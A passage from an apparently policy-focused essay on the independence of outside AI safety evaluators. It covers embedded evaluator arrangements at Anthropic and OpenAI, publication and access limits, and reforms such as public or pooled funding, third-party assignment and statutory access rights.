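METR's arrangement looks more independent. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had moved into its offices, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, by default, the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

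Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part more clearly than Accenture, which is paid for the work and also has a joint business with Anthropic. Accenture is a very large consultancy, so the relationship may bring in too small a share of its income to make it dependent on Anthropic, but that income could still matter a good deal to the managers who run the joint business.

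Two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic disputed that it had sought such control in every discussion. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. That would give a new evaluator who wanted more freedom a reason to write an agreeable first report.

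OpenAI signed agreements with its four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot object merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

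The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain staff, and are not checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Zvi mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. If the report is correct, Goodfire is now assessing a possible buyer. Few conflict rules mention takeover talks, and a drafter could add them to the clause on job negotiations.

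Access to staff also depends on whether they feel free to speak. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, employees who read about the dismissals may say less to the next evaluator.

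These arrangements will also create new conflicts of interest for standards bodies. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works under binding agreements. If the team's members signed these personally, each would have a contractual relationship with a provider. The EU's bar on such relationships might then exclude them from the Scientific Panel, even though Anthropic doesn't pay them. Their colleagues at METR would be easier to admit, because the embedded team is not allowed to share its work even with METR researchers on other Anthropic projects.

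The companies have also discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once. This would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on one company, the kind of tie Pham-Kanter linked most clearly to favourable votes.

### Ways to reduce the dependence

Public funding is the simplest way to replace developers' fees. METR already earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to develop tests: by governments alone, by governments working with contractors, by outside organisations with government grants, and by companies. In the first three, evaluators don't have to ask a developer for money.

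But governments would have to pay enough to attract evaluators. Barnes's point about hiring applies to them too, because an agency paying ordinary public salaries would compete with developers for the same people. Public money also ties evaluators to the authority that pays them. If the AI Office pays an evaluator and relies on its findings in a case against a company, the company may argue that the evaluator found what the Office wanted. Having a separate public body award the contracts could weaken that objection.

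With a pooled fund, companies would still pay for evaluators, but no company would choose which ones to pay. Suppose five developers each contribute 4 million euros a year, and the fund pays an evaluator 2 million. No single developer could cut the evaluator's fee. But if one developer contributed 12 of the 20 million and could leave at any time, the fund's managers would have almost as much reason to please it as its own contractors do. Contributions should therefore be compulsory, and the companies should have no say in how the fund spends them.

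Having a third party assign evaluators would address who chooses them as well as who pays them, as the Gujarat experiment did for pollution auditors. But AI has far fewer evaluators to draw from. Perhaps only three teams could assess whether a model helps with biological weapons, and if one of them had a contract with a competitor, the official would have only two to choose from. Developers could be allowed to object to an assignment for a stated reason, such as that contract, but not to keep objecting until they get the team they want.

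None of these reforms guarantees access to models, which even evaluators with independent funding need. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help with biological attacks, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before release. It received four and had to reduce the scope of its work. According to NPR, AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

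Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, as quoted by the Assembly Committee, would do part of this. Developers would have to give evaluators their most capable models and an unredacted copy of their latest risk report, and answer relevant questions reasonably. The evaluator would publish a review that said whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims and whether the redactions were appropriate. It would have to protect confidential information but could generally publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

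Requiring "reasonable" answers would leave room for delay, so a law should also set a minimum testing period and let a regulator settle disputes about access. Otherwise a developer could comply by handing over the model a few days before launch. The law should give the right of access to whichever qualified evaluator the authority appoints. If the developer could still pick the evaluator, those hoping to be picked would have a reason not to use their full rights.

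The EU already has part of such a system. When the Commission appoints a member of the Scientific Panel to evaluate a model, that member gets access through the Commission and does not need the developer's goodwill. If the Commission used this power regularly, researchers could learn how frontier models work without first becoming contractors for a company, and there would be more experts to choose from for later panels.
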